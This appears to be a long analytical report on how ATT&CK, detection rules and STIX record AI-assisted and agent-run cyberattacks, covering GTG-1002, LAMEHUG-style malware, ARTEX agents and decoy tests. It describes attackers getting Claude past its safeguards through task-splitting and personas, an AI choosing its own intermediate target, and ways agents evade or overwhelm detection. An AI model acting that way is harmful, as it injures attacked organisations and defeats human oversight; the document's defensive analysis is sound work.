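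### How well the study supports its conclusions

All 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK, but the way they were collected weakens this as evidence of its coverage. Anthropic banned more than 832 accounts during the year and selected these because it had enough detail to map their activity. It then searched the summaries for tactics, techniques and procedures, so it could have missed behaviour that has no ATT&CK name. The study shows that a great deal of AI-assisted activity fits existing labels, but it can't show how much doesn't.

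GTG-1002's score is also weak evidence about scaffolding. A score of 100 requires full marks in every part, and 65 of the 100 points are for threat and impact. Anthropic believed a state sponsored the group, and the group had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets. The group would probably have scored very highly even if people had typed most of the commands. Guru and colleagues don't show how much of the score came from the scaffolding, or compare GTG-1002 with a similar group that lacked it.

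Some of the reasoning is circular, because the score gives extra points for interfaces that can automate an attack, and Anthropic then uses a high score as evidence that automation makes attackers dangerous. These points seem to have had little effect in practice. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, so the points could not distinguish most of them from one another, and people who used only the chat window had statistically similar scores.

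Movement inside networks may present a similar problem. Guru and colleagues describe it as one of the activities that "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If this means that accounts received points for moving inside networks, it is unsurprising that doing so predicts a high score. If it only means that such accounts tended to score highly, the finding is more informative, though it still rests on 54 accounts.

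Anthropic scored the accounts partly by using Claude and its own classifiers, which are programs that sort activity by type or risk. Claude graded each person's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools, and the classifiers contributed to the impact score. Guru and colleagues tested the effect of Claude's grades by ranking the accounts again without technical skill. The top six stayed in the same order, and the two rankings of all 832 accounts had a correlation of 0.96. This is good evidence that Claude's grading of skill didn't determine the results. They report no equivalent test for the classifiers or the interface points.

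All the data come from one company, Anthropic. The attacker in Mexico also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so Anthropic's records would have contained only part of that operation. The records would also leave out anything attackers did by hand. Guru and colleagues report that attacks on cloud infrastructure and on Kerberos, a system for signing in to company networks, were relatively rare, meaning that few people asked Claude for help with them. People may have used other tools, or Claude may have refused to help. An account isn't necessarily one attacker, because a person can open several and a group can share one.

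The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that attackers with similar lists of techniques can differ greatly in how they use AI. The stronger claim, that the worst attackers are dangerous because an agent orchestrates their attacks, depends mostly on GTG-1002.

### The proposal for cross-cutting categories

Guru and colleagues think ATT&CK should be able to record four behaviours by AI systems: running a whole chain of attack stages, changing direction in response to what they find, acting without human intervention, and selecting targets. They call for "cross-cutting categories", which would apply across several techniques, and were in talks with MITRE about how ATT&CK could capture such behaviour. Their study contains no definitions or sample entries for these categories, so it is unclear what evidence an analyst would need before using one.

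Applying the four behaviours to earlier cases shows why the definitions matter:

| Behaviour | Morris worm | Caldera's planner | GTG-1002 | Monterrey water utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a chain of stages | Yes, in a set order | Yes, after the break-in | Partly, with ordinary code moving it between phases | Partly |
| Changes direction | Only to the next method on its list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
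| Acts without human intervention | Yes | Yes | Not throughout, because people approved major decisions | Unclear |
| Selects targets | Yes | Only machines in the test network | Only systems inside organisations that people had chosen | Yes, the gateway |

Defining the categories by behaviour alone would be consistent with the rest of ATT&CK, but the Morris worm would then qualify for at least three of them, so they wouldn't single out AI agents. If MITRE limited the categories to AI, analysts would need evidence that a model was involved, which victims often lack. Read strictly, the requirement for no human intervention would exclude Anthropic's main example, GTG-1002, as a whole, although individual stages might still meet it.

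The categories also don't fit easily into ATT&CK's existing layers. A tactic is the purpose of an action, and linking several actions doesn't give an agent a separate purpose. An optional field naming the controller, on the link between a Campaign and each technique, would match "cross-cutting" better than a new technique for orchestration would.

Target selection most deserves its own label, because it changes how an analyst should interpret an attack, as it did in Monterrey. The number of stages an agent completed by itself reveals much less about what the attacker wanted.

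### The AI techniques in ATT&CK

The AI techniques that MITRE has added treat AI as something attackers use or something they attack:

| Technique | Version | Tactic | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) | Before 19 | Resource Development | Resource |
| Query Public AI Services (T1682) | 19 | Reconnaissance | Resource |
| Generate Content (T1683) | 19 | Resource Development | Resource, but not required |
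| Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | 20 | Execution | Target |
| Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | 20 | Execution | Target, and sometimes also a resource |

MITRE's Resource Development category covers what attackers create, buy or steal to support an operation, such as domains, email accounts and certificates. MITRE's main label for GTG-1002's use of AI, T1588.007, belongs to this category. It therefore groups Claude Code with resources like rented servers, although Claude also chose most of the steps.

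The examples under T1588.007 involve very different uses of AI. MITRE lists GTG-1002 alongside attackers who used a language model to generate a script for destructive attacks in Poland in 2025, a group called Contagious Interview that appears to have used AI to make images, and the Russian group APT28, whose LAMEHUG malware can query a model for commands.

Query Public AI Services is narrower and covers attackers who use a chatbot or similar service to research targets. MITRE's examples are APT42, which looked for official email addresses, and Kimsuky, which looked for think tanks and experts to target with phishing. In both cases the model supplied information and the group decided what to do with it.

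MITRE's *Generate Content* technique doesn't require AI, and it treats audio and video the same way as written material. It excludes malicious code, which belongs under Develop Capabilities, according to a description reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. Malware written by a model therefore gets the same label as malware written by a person.

Version 20 introduced techniques in which AI is the target. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide to the new version, counts nine additions to ATT&CK's section for company networks, including the two prompt injection techniques and Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696), listed under Stealth. 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, a Japanese news report on the release, also mentions the theft of app-specific passwords and the removal of data by AI agents. The latter sounds like delegation but may refer to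 attackers misusing a victim's own agent, since it was added alongside prompt injection. MITRE has since issued a minor revision, version 20.1.

In ATLAS, a direct prompt injection comes from someone using the model, while an indirect one reaches the model through another source, such as a website or database. The ATLAS entry, MITRE's *Direct*, includes attackers who want to misuse the model itself, such as to produce harmful content. If the ATT&CK technique has the same scope, it could cover the way GTG-1002 got round Claude's safeguards. That would record how the group obtained Claude's help, but not which steps Claude then chose.

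In its notes on version 20, MITRE calls the new techniques "AI-focused and AI-enabled". It doesn't define these terms, but they seem to mean attacks on AI and attacks that use AI. MITRE has no similar term for attacks that AI controls.

Hermes Codex's *mitre attack v19 analysis* overstates the change by presenting version 19 as official recognition of "Agentic AI Exploitation". The two techniques it lists are for research and for making content, and neither requires an agent. Version 19 did add the GTG-1002 Campaign, which involves an agent, but that entry records a single case and doesn't define a behaviour that analysts can label in other attacks.

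### Why MITRE might leave autonomy out

MITRE seems to regard AI mainly as a tool. In the entry for T1588.007, it describes an attacker who uses a public language model as "essentially outsourcing or automating certain tasks to the tool". This is accurate for someone who has a chatbot translate a phishing email, but less so for the Monterrey case, in which Claude proposed a task that its operator had apparently not thought of.

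Accounts of version 19 describe MITRE's reasoning more fully. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that MITRE focuses on behaviour rather than particular tools, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. Hermes Codex similarly reports MITRE's view as being that AI changes an attack's scale and tools but not the adversary's aims.

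This is a good reason not to create an AI version of each technique. A stolen password gives an agent the same access as a person, and the company has to change it either way. But this leaves open whether ATT&CK should record who or what chose the actions. Guru and colleagues agree that existing labels cover the actions, but their complaint is about the decisions that connect those actions. Monterrey is also a partial exception to the view that AI leaves the adversary's aims unchanged, because Claude added an intermediate goal of its own.

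### Could victims see it?

The first practical objection to an autonomy label is that victims usually can't tell whether it applies. MITRE acknowledges a similar difficulty with its AI techniques. Its *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) advises defenders to look instead for related stages such as Initial Access, and *Detection of Generate Content* (2026) gives the same advice for material that attackers prepare elsewhere.

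MITRE added both techniques anyway, so poor visibility alone isn't enough reason to reject an autonomy label. ATT&CK is useful for intelligence as well as for alarms, and an AI company or an investigator with access to an attacker's server can sometimes see what the victim can't. Anthropic, for instance, is developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps or change direction by themselves, which it can do because the prompts and outputs pass through its systems.

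Victims sometimes find evidence of AI too. MITRE records that LazyWiper, a destructive program, is believed to have been written by a language model, based on nonsensical comments in its code. Such comments don't show whether the model also chose when or where to use the program. An autonomy label would therefore often depend on an AI company's account that nobody else could check.

A missing label could also mislead. If MITRE labeled only confirmed cases, many unlabeled records would involve agents that nobody had identified. An analyst counting the labels might conclude that delegated attacks were rare, or that they mostly affected customers of the companies that publish the most. An "unknown" value would reduce this risk if contributors used it instead of leaving the field blank.

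### Would it change the defence?

The second objection is that defenders would respond the same way whether or not they knew an agent was in control. They would still repair the flaw, replace the stolen passwords and remove the intruder's hidden accounts. Adding a label might give them false confidence. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes a case study of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, in which high coverage of ATT&CK techniques hid gaps in the underlying defences. A company could likewise mark "AI orchestration" as covered on its chart without being able to stop an agent.

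Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (October 2026) recommends changing some defences to respond to "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use ARTEX and similar agentic frameworks for security testing. If an intruder can get from one machine to the next in seconds, a company may need to disconnect an account automatically instead of waiting for an analyst to read the alert. A fast script would call for the same response, though, and defenders can measure the speed of an intrusion without knowing what is controlling it. For this purpose, a record of the time between steps would be more useful than an autonomy label.

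Knowing who or what controls an attack matters more when a defence blocks one route. The Morris worm had no way round the folder that Purdue's staff created. An agent or a person might work out the problem from the error message and try something else, so a cautious response team should already prepare for an intruder who adapts. Learning that it faced a fixed script would help the team most, because it could then be more confident that blocking the script's next step would be enough.

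For AI companies, autonomy changes the defence much more directly. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic blocks some prohibited requests on its most capable models as they arrive. A company that recognises an agent running an attack can also close the account, which stops the agent's work against every target at once. A shared label could help AI companies warn one another about the same kind of misuse, even if most victims could never apply the label themselves.

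## Malware that asks a language model for its commands, and what detection rules lose

Most victims can't close an attacker's AI account, so they depend on detection rules, which search a company's logs for signs of an attack. A rule works only if the next attack leaves a sign the rule covers. Malware that gets its commands from a language model makes some of these signs less predictable.

LAMEHUG was the first known malware of this kind used in a real operation. Ukraine's computer emergency response team described it in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (CERT-UA, 2025), published on 17 July. A week earlier, according to The Hacker News (2025), the team had received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies. The senders used compromised accounts and posed as ministry officials. The team linked the campaign to the Russian state group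 APT28 with medium confidence.

### How LAMEHUG gets its commands

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that LAMEHUG, which it calls PROMPTSTEAL, poses as an image generator. While it guides the victim through making a picture, it sends prompts in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder, a model that writes code. The model runs on Hugging Face, a service that hosts AI models, and the malware probably reaches it with stolen access tokens.

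Google published two of the stored requests. One is for commands that collect details about the computer, its running programs and its network. The other is for commands that copy the user's documents. Both specify the folder where the results should go. LAMEHUG runs whatever commands the model returns, then sends the collected data to the attackers' server.

The security company Splunk describes LAMEHUG as adapting its behaviour to evade detection, which is hard to reconcile with Google's finding that the commands are "blindly executed". The stored requests to the model are the same on every machine and contain nothing about that machine's defences, and the model never receives the results of its commands. The commands may still differ between runs, because language models usually generate text partly at random. LAMEHUG works more like a fixed script with two blanks that a model fills in,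 so it is not an AI agent.

### The 25 labels in MITRE's record

MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), created in April 2026, lists 25 techniques and sub-techniques for the malware. Some follow directly from the malware's stored requests to the model. For example, a request for details of running programs should lead to Process Discovery (T1057), regardless of how the model words the command.

Other labels depend on which commands the model generates. MITRE lists Windows Management Instrumentation (T1047), a part of Windows for querying and managing computers, because LAMEHUG can use it to collect system information. The stored request doesn't mention it, so the model presumably generated commands that used it in the runs that analysts examined. On another machine, the model might generate PowerShell commands, which have a different label (T1059.001). Identical copies of LAMEHUG could therefore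 get different labels, although both would get System Information Discovery (T1082).

MITRE files LAMEHUG's connection to the model under Web Service: Bidirectional Communication (T1102.002). Analysts normally use this label for attackers who exchange commands and results with a victim's machine through a legitimate website. MITRE notes beside the label that LAMEHUG's commands come from the model. But beside System Information Discovery, it describes the commands as "returned from C2", the attackers' command-and-control channel. Someone who read only that entry would assume the attackers had written them.

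### Later malware that relies on a model

The same Google report covers PROMPTFLUX, which prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code, hourly in one version. It also covers QUIETVAULT, which steals developers' credentials and then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds HONESTCUE, which gets code from Gemini and runs it in memory to fetch a second piece of malware. The May edition (2026) describes new features of PROMPTSPY, a program for taking over Android phones.

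| Malware | What the model supplies | What can vary between runs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | Windows commands | The wording of the commands, and sometimes the method | The stored requests, the connection to Hugging Face and the collection folder |
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware's code | The file's contents and hash | The connection to Gemini and the copy saved to run at startup |
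| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and starts another program | The wording of that code | The stored request, the connection to Gemini and the step that compiles code in memory |
| PROMPTSPY | Taps and swipes | The actions, the goal, the model access keys and the relay server | The main part of the stored request and the reading of the phone's screen |

PROMPTSPY is the closest of these to an AI agent. It sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and the model replies with a tap or swipe and where to make it. What the screen shows can therefore affect the next step, which isn't true of LAMEHUG.

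A captured copy of the malware doesn't always show what the attacker wanted. LAMEHUG's requests make its purpose fairly obvious. HONESTCUE requests ordinary-looking code, and Google notes that the request is unlikely to seem malicious out of context. PROMPTSPY gets its goal from a separate routine, so its main stored request shows how the program operates a phone but not the purpose. This limits what other companies could learn if investigators shared the stored requests as indicators.

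The model connection is also a better clue on some computers than on others. A program that contacts Hugging Face is suspicious on an accountant's computer if nobody in the office uses the service, but it may be routine on a software developer's. QUIETVAULT is harder still to detect this way, because it uses an AI tool that the owner installed and probably uses every day.

Much of this malware was unfinished when Google described it. The function that rewrites PROMPTFLUX was switched off in the sample Google examined, and Google thought HONESTCUE was probably still a proof of concept. But attackers had used LAMEHUG and QUIETVAULT in real operations. These cases are good evidence that malware can get its instructions from a model, but they don't show that doing so helped it evade detection rules. Google published LAMEHUG's requests but did not compare the commands the model returned on different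 runs.

### How a detection rule is written

A detection rule specifies which logs to search, what pattern to look for and which matches to ignore. In Sigma, an open format for sharing rules, the author can also add tags, including ATT&CK identifiers that show the security team which behaviour the rule is meant to detect. The software doesn't use these tags to find matches.

A team that wanted to catch LAMEHUG could write several quite different rules:

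| Pattern | Possible tag | If the model rewords its command | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact text of a command from an earlier infection | T1082 | The rule fails | Very few |
| A newly arrived program that collects details of hardware, services and running programs within a minute | T1082 | The rule usually works | Inventory software |
| An unfamiliar program that contacts Hugging Face and then starts a command window | T1102.002 | The rule works | Developers' tools |
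| Many documents copied into a new folder and then sent out of the company | T1074.001 | The rule works | Backups |

The first two rules are both correctly tagged T1082. Either one would mark that technique as covered on a chart of the team's ATT&CK coverage, although the first rule might never fire again.

Broader rules catch more variants of an attack because they describe it more loosely, but for the same reason they also match more legitimate software. A team that replaced all its exact-text rules with broad ones could get so many false alarms that it starts ignoring the alerts.

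### Bianco's pyramid of pain

In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked the signs of an attack in a "pyramid of pain", by how hard each is for an attacker to change once defenders start looking for it. File hashes are at the bottom, because changing a single character gives a file a new hash. Tactics, techniques and procedures are at the top, because an attacker who can no longer use a familiar method has to learn another. The pyramid implies that defenders should build detection as high up it as possible.

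Bianco had human attackers in mind, and a model changes some of the costs:

| Layer, from the bottom | Bianco's rating of the change | What a model adds |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Trivial | Little, because attackers could already change them at will |
| IP addresses | Easy | Little, because attackers still need servers or other people's machines |
| Domain names | Simple | Little |
| Traces on machines and networks, such as file names and command text | Annoying | New versions on every run |
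| Tools | Challenging | New tools in hours |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Tough | Ready knowledge of many known methods |

A changing controller most weakens the detection layers that cover traces and tools. In the past, a rule that recognised a tool could remain useful for months because rewriting the tool took skilled work. In the Mexican breach, Claude wrote and revised its own tools during the intrusion.

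The top layer holds up better, but unevenly. Procedures are now as easy to vary as the text of a command. Techniques are harder to vary because there are only so many ways to get a password out of Windows, though an agent can switch between them without having to learn each one first. Tactics hardly change, because an intruder who wants documents still has to find them, collect them and get them out.

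Defenders can also disrupt malware that depends on a model by cutting off its access to that model. Attackers can usually replace a domain easily, but a copy of LAMEHUG that loses access to Hugging Face has nowhere to get its commands. PROMPTSPY's developers apparently anticipated this problem, since their program can receive new Gemini access keys and a new relay server while it is running.

### Detection Strategies and Analytics in version 18

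Until October 2025, each ATT&CK technique came with general advice on detection. In version 18, MITRE replaced this advice with Detection Strategies, which set out approaches to detecting particular behaviours. Each strategy contains Analytics, which specify what to look for on a particular platform, which logs to use and which values a company should adjust for itself.

The part of ATT&CK for company networks had 691 Detection Strategies in that version. It also had 691 techniques and sub-techniques (216 and 475), so MITRE seems to have written one strategy for each. The 1,739 Analytics averaged about two and a half per strategy.

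Many of MITRE's strategies have titles that refer to behaviour or a chain of events, and the one for remote access tools is called "Tool-Agnostic". The strategy for two-way communication through a web service combines evidence about processes and network traffic. This is roughly the third rule in the LAMEHUG table, and it applies whether a person, a server or a model wrote the commands that came back.

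Version 18 therefore gives some support to the reply that ATT&CK describes behaviour, whoever chose it. MITRE moved its detection advice towards the signs that change least when the controller changes. But an Analytic is still a description that each company has to turn into a working rule, and a rule that looks for a chain of events can also be evaded. If it expects three events within ten minutes, it will miss an agent that spreads them over a day or finds a way to skip the second.

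### Six ways in and four rules

An example with invented numbers helps separate the effect of variety from the effect of persistence. Suppose an intruder can use any of six methods to reach a goal, and each attempt has a 50% chance of working. The company's rules always catch four of the methods, meaning that at least one rule raises an alert, and never catch the other two.

An agent that picks a method at random and tries once gets caught four times in six, or 67% of the time. To succeed unseen, it has to pick one of the two uncovered methods, and the method has to work:

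2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%

A more persistent agent keeps trying methods it hasn't used until one works. It has the same 1/6 chance of succeeding unseen at the first attempt. It can also pick an uncovered method, fail, pick the other uncovered method from the five that remain, and succeed:

2/6 × 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/60

These add up to 11/60, or about 18%. In every other case the agent eventually tries a covered method, so the rules catch it 82% of the time. Persisting raises the agent's chance of being caught by 15 percentage points, but its chance of succeeding undetected by less than two.

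That result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | One try: caught | One try: succeeds unseen | Until success: caught | Until success: succeeds unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 17% | 82% | 18% |
| Each attempt works 90% of the time | 67% | 30% | 69% | 31% |
| Each attempt works 10% of the time | 67% | 3% | 96% | 4% |
| Rules catch only one method | 17% | 42% | 33% | 67% |
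| The agent knows which two methods the rules miss and uses them first | 0% | 50% | 25% | 75% |

If detection rules cover most of the methods an agent might try, continuing to try new ones mostly raises its chance of being detected. Where the rules cover few methods, trying more of them mostly helps the attacker, because the agent will usually find one that works before it tries one that a rule detects. An agent that could work out which security software a company runs, and what that software tends to miss, would be a much bigger problem than one that simply keeps trying.

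The fourth row also shows how varying the method of attack weakens defenses based on the last attack. Suppose the company's only rule covers the method that an intruder used last month. The rule always catches a person who sticks to that method, but if an agent picks a method at random and tries once, the rule has a 17% chance of catching it, even if the same person is behind the agent and the rule is perfectly written.

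Agents may not choose their methods at random, though. If agents running on a particular model start with the same method three times in four, a single rule for that method catches 75% of one-try attacks. The rule would work as well against every attacker who used that model, including ones the company had never encountered. But if the model were popular, so many attackers would start the same way that attacks would be harder to attribute.

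The table also doesn't cover what happens after an alert. If nobody acts on the alerts, the persistent agent can try all six methods and reaches its goal 98% of the time, compared with 50% for the agent that tries once. The rules perform as before, but they only help if a person or an automated response stops the agent before it finishes.

### What 59 runs of the same framework had in common

The example gives no real figures for how much an agent's steps vary, but an experiment with ARTEX, a framework for running attacks with AI agents, provides some related evidence. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised security testing. The operator supplies a target and an objective. One agent divides the objective into tasks, other agents carry them out with security tools, and the framework keeps their findings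 in a shared record. Within weeks, criminals and groups linked to China were using it.

Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports 59 runs of a modified version called AntiFox, in a replica of a company's Amazon cloud. Tracebit gave the agents limited access at the start and planted decoys that no legitimate user would have a reason to touch. It used six different models:

| Model | Median time to first decoy | Runs that reached an objective |
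|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 sec | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 sec | 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 sec | 5 of 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 sec | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 sec | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 sec | 0 of 10 |

Whatever route the agents took, they touched a decoy in every run, so a rule that watches the decoys doesn't need to predict the route. GPT-6 Astra took several times longer than the others to touch one, but it never reached an objective, so its slowness is not evidence of better stealth.

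These figures measure outcomes, and two runs that touched a decoy after three minutes could have taken quite different steps to get there. To measure how much the steps vary, a researcher would have to repeat the same task with the same model, label every step, and count how many techniques any two runs shared. Human testers would have to do the same task for comparison, since people also vary.

The agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without decoys or traps, but in only 11 of 59 runs with them. This drop is weak evidence of how well alerts alone would have protected the company, because the traps did more than raise alerts. One was a fake security report that described vulnerable systems as decoys, which could steer an agent away from a route that would have worked. Tracebit sells decoys and designed the test environment, so the perfect detection rate is less surprising than it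 would be in somebody else's network.

### Fast, noisy and familiar

Reports on real intrusions in 2026 mostly agree that AI-run attacks are fast and use known methods. CyberInsider describes a campaign in which a criminal used a coding chatbot and written instructions to build a system for stealing credentials. The attacker planned and launched it in less than six hours, and it collected thousands of credentials. Agents ran the scans, dealt with errors and changed IP addresses without constant supervision. Google's researchers thought the speed and independence were new but the hacking techniques were not. As of September, they had not seen attackers run a fully autonomous system that found unknown flaws and exploited them against real targets.

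When Google announced in November that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived, its view of the methods had not changed. In *Google*, a news story for The Hill, Mancini (2026) quotes Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, who said the attacks exploited problems that companies had left unfixed rather than relying on "groundbreaking methods". *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), THE Journal's round-up of research released around the Black Hat security conference in August, similarly concludes that phishing, stolen credentials and badly configured systems were still the main risks.

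Cisco Talos found that the new frameworks use widely available scanners, and that attackers run ARTEX alongside established hacking tools such as VShell and AdaptixC2. A company that already detects those tools doesn't need a new rule when an agent uses them. The findings also fit the study of 832 banned accounts, in which every observation matched an existing label.

The attacks are often noisy as well. In intrusions that Google investigated and Tracebit summarises, one agent generated 240 log events while trying to take control of a server through its database. Another looked up more than 110,000 entries in a company's directory of users and machines. A third used an application's notification feature to email over 1,300 employees, and Tracebit points out that nobody has a detection rule for this. ATT&CK probably has a label for it, but defenders would still need to write a rule to detect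 it.

Even a noisy attack may also not be stopped in time. The 240 events were mixed in with everything else in the logs, and someone had to work out which of them mattered while the agent carried on. Tracebit quotes an FBI advisory reporting that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Google reported one case that took 15 minutes. Cisco Talos warns that people may be unable to identify, assess and stop attacks at this speed, so the weak point may be the human response rather than the detection rules.

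### Reports of quieter attacks

The people who defend the Black Hat conference network also see noisy agents. In TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026), James Pope, who leads the conference's security operations centre, says that agents scan everything and try one thing after another. His colleague Neil Wyler says the defenders' greatest defence at the moment is that the agents "trip every wire".

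The same article describes an exception. Michael Freeman, who directs threat research at ServiceNow, said his team had observed a Chinese group using scaffolding to slow its agents down. An agent would break into a building management system and then make only a couple of probes every few days, while the group ran noisy attacks elsewhere to keep the defenders busy.

Freeman's account is one company's description of one group, and he acknowledged that security companies have an interest in exaggerating the threat from AI. It is still plausible, because slowing an agent down takes little more than an instruction to wait, and Wyler said he would advise a team of testers to do that. The evidence for noisy agents is also biased, because defenders can describe only the attacks they notice. In addition, the network at a conference full of people trying out hacking tools is not typical.

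Agents are therefore probably noisy because of how attackers currently set them up, and defenders can't rely on that lasting. Quieter agents would first weaken detection rules that depend on speed. A rule that fires after 50 failed sign-ins in an hour won't fire after two in a week. Decoys would also become less effective, because a cautious agent touches fewer systems. If each system an agent touches has a 5% chance of being a decoy, an agent that touches 100 systems has a 99% chance of setting off an alert, while one that touches ten has a 40% chance.

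A rule based on an attack's effect is less sensitive to pace if it looks back far enough. It can still detect documents that an attacker copied into a folder over three weeks. But the company has to keep three weeks of logs and search all of them, which costs more than checking the last ten minutes. The noisy attacks would also distort the company's records. Analysts would label them in detail, and anyone who later compared the incidents would see a clumsy attacker that the rules had caught every time.

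## Sharing a delegated attack: a worked STIX record

A company that has investigated an attack can warn others by sending them a record in STIX, a format their security software can read directly. The standards body OASIS maintains STIX, and its members approved version 2.1 on 10 June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). That was more than four years before the GTG-1002 campaign, so its designers probably had people and ordinary software in mind.

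### Which STIX objects can have a goal

A STIX record consists of objects, such as a campaign or a tool, and relationships that connect them. Seven kinds of object in OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2021) cover most of what an analyst would want to record about an intrusion:

| Object | What it describes | Field for a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | A person, group or organisation believed to have malicious intent | `goals` |
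| Intrusion set | Behaviour and resources that seem to belong to one organisation | `goals` |
| Campaign | Attacks on particular targets over a period of time | `objective` |
| Attack pattern | A way of attacking, such as an ATT&CK technique | None |
| Tool | Legitimate software that attackers use | None |
| Malware | Malicious software | None |
| Infrastructure | Servers, software services and other supporting resources | None |

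An analyst can use an intrusion set to group attacks that look like one organisation's work, then link it to a threat actor after finding out who was responsible. MITRE's *The ATT&CK Specification* lists ATT&CK's Groups as intrusion sets.

STIX can record goals for attackers and their campaigns, but not for anything they use. OASIS defines a campaign's objective as what the threat actor or intrusion set hopes to accomplish. For the Monterrey intrusion, that would be data theft, so there is no place to record Claude's intermediate goal of getting into the gateway.

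### The GTG-1002 campaign in STIX

A small record of the espionage campaign might look like this, with an arrow for each relationship:

```
Campaign: Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign
  objective: steal information from about 30 organisations
  attributed-to → intrusion set: GTG-1002
  targets       → technology, finance, chemicals, government
  uses          → attack pattern: Exploit Public-Facing Application
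  uses          → attack pattern: Valid Accounts
  uses          → tool: network scanner
  uses          → infrastructure: penetration testing servers

Intrusion set: GTG-1002
  attributed-to → threat actor: the operators
                  (type: nation-state, role: director)
```

In the file, each arrow is a separate object with its own optional confidence rating, so an analyst can record being nearly certain that the group exploited a public-facing server and much less certain that it worked for a state. OASIS specifies that objects in the same file don't count as related unless one of these arrows connects them.

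The record has no malware object because Anthropic published no sample of the exploit code. It also leaves out Claude, and an analyst who wants to add Claude has to decide which object type to use.

### Claude Code as a tool, infrastructure or a threat actor

Claude Code fits the definition of a tool fairly well. It is legitimate software, and the tool object has a field for its version. OASIS's suggested tool types include vulnerability scanners and remote access programs but not AI agents. The list is open, though, so an analyst could write "ai-agent".

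Recording Claude Code as a tool puts it in the same category as the network scanner, even though Claude decided what to scan. The standard relationships also make it awkward to show what the agent did. A campaign, threat actor or piece of malware can "use" an attack pattern, but OASIS defines no such relationship for a tool, so the relationship has to run from the attack pattern to the tool that carries it out.

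This causes a further problem, because every record that mentions Exploit Public-Facing Application can point to the same MITRE object. An arrow from that object to Claude Code would look like a statement about the technique in general. OASIS's examples suggest a way round this. They include one attack pattern for spear phishing (targeted fraudulent email) in general and another for spear phishing "as Practiced by Adversary X", both with the same external identifier. An analyst could create a version of each technique for GTG-1002 and keep the technique's ATT&CK number, though this would make the record much longer.

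Infrastructure is also a reasonable choice, because OASIS includes software services in the definition and the model ran on a service that Anthropic provided. In STIX, infrastructure can also "control" malware, which would suit LAMEHUG, since a hosted model supplies its commands. For GTG-1002, though, a recipient whose software automatically blocks infrastructure listed in attack records might cut off employees who use Claude for work. The label also suggests a place the attack came from, but Claude did considerably more than host it.

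Recording Claude as a threat actor would let the analyst list its intermediate goals and connect it directly to each technique. One of the threat actor roles OASIS suggests is "agent", meaning one who carries out attacks for themselves or at someone else's direction. The "director" role would suit the operators.

But OASIS defines threat actors as "actual individuals, groups, or organizations", and Claude is none of these. There is also little evidence that it had malicious intent. MITRE records that the operators got round its safeguards by splitting the attacks into separate tasks and using personas. STIX has no standard relationship between a director and an agent, so the analyst would have to use the vague "related-to" or invent one. Worse, anyone who searched for Claude's past attacks would find those of many unrelated operators and might mistake them for one attacker's history. *STIX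 Version 2.1* (2025), a set of corrections from OASIS, added "private-sector" to the types of threat actor but nothing for AI.

The tool object is the least misleading of these choices, but it still leaves much of the delegation unrecorded:

| Fact about the attack | Where it could go in standard STIX | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's instruction | A description or a note | Software can't compare it reliably |
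| The model version | The tool's version field | Claude Code and the model inside it have different versions |
| The degree of autonomy | A description | Analysts may use "autonomous" in different ways |
| Human approvals | A description | The approval isn't connected to the step it allowed |

A second tool object for the model would solve the version problem if the analyst knew the version. Anthropic says in its September 2026 report that the attackers in its cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but each of those names covers several versions.

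The standard field for an attacker's sophistication also becomes confusing. OASIS defines it as the skill a threat actor must have to perform the attack. If an agent supplies most of that skill, "minimal" may describe the operator accurately, but recipients will expect a crude attack.

### Adding the controller with an extension

STIX allows anyone to define extra fields, and they can go on relationships as well as on objects. MITRE already distributes objects of its own this way, including its Detection Strategies. An optional field for the controller, on the link between a campaign and a technique, is therefore technically possible without any change to STIX. One link in the GTG-1002 record might become:

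```
Campaign uses → Exploit Public-Facing Application
  controller:    ai_agent
  model_version: unknown
  instruction:   withheld
  approved_by:   person
  evidence:      ai_company_logs
```

These fields express the degree of autonomy better than a single percentage for the whole campaign, because a reader could count how many techniques the agent controlled and how many of those a person approved. A company sharing its own case could also write a separate record for each victim, to avoid mixing a network that people explored by hand with one that Claude explored.

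Analysts could still fill in the extension's fields differently. If the operator approved a plan with ten steps, one analyst might record ten approvals and another only the first. Two companies could also invent similar fields with different meanings. OASIS has a shared repository where its committee can publish extensions, which would help if the companies agreed on one.

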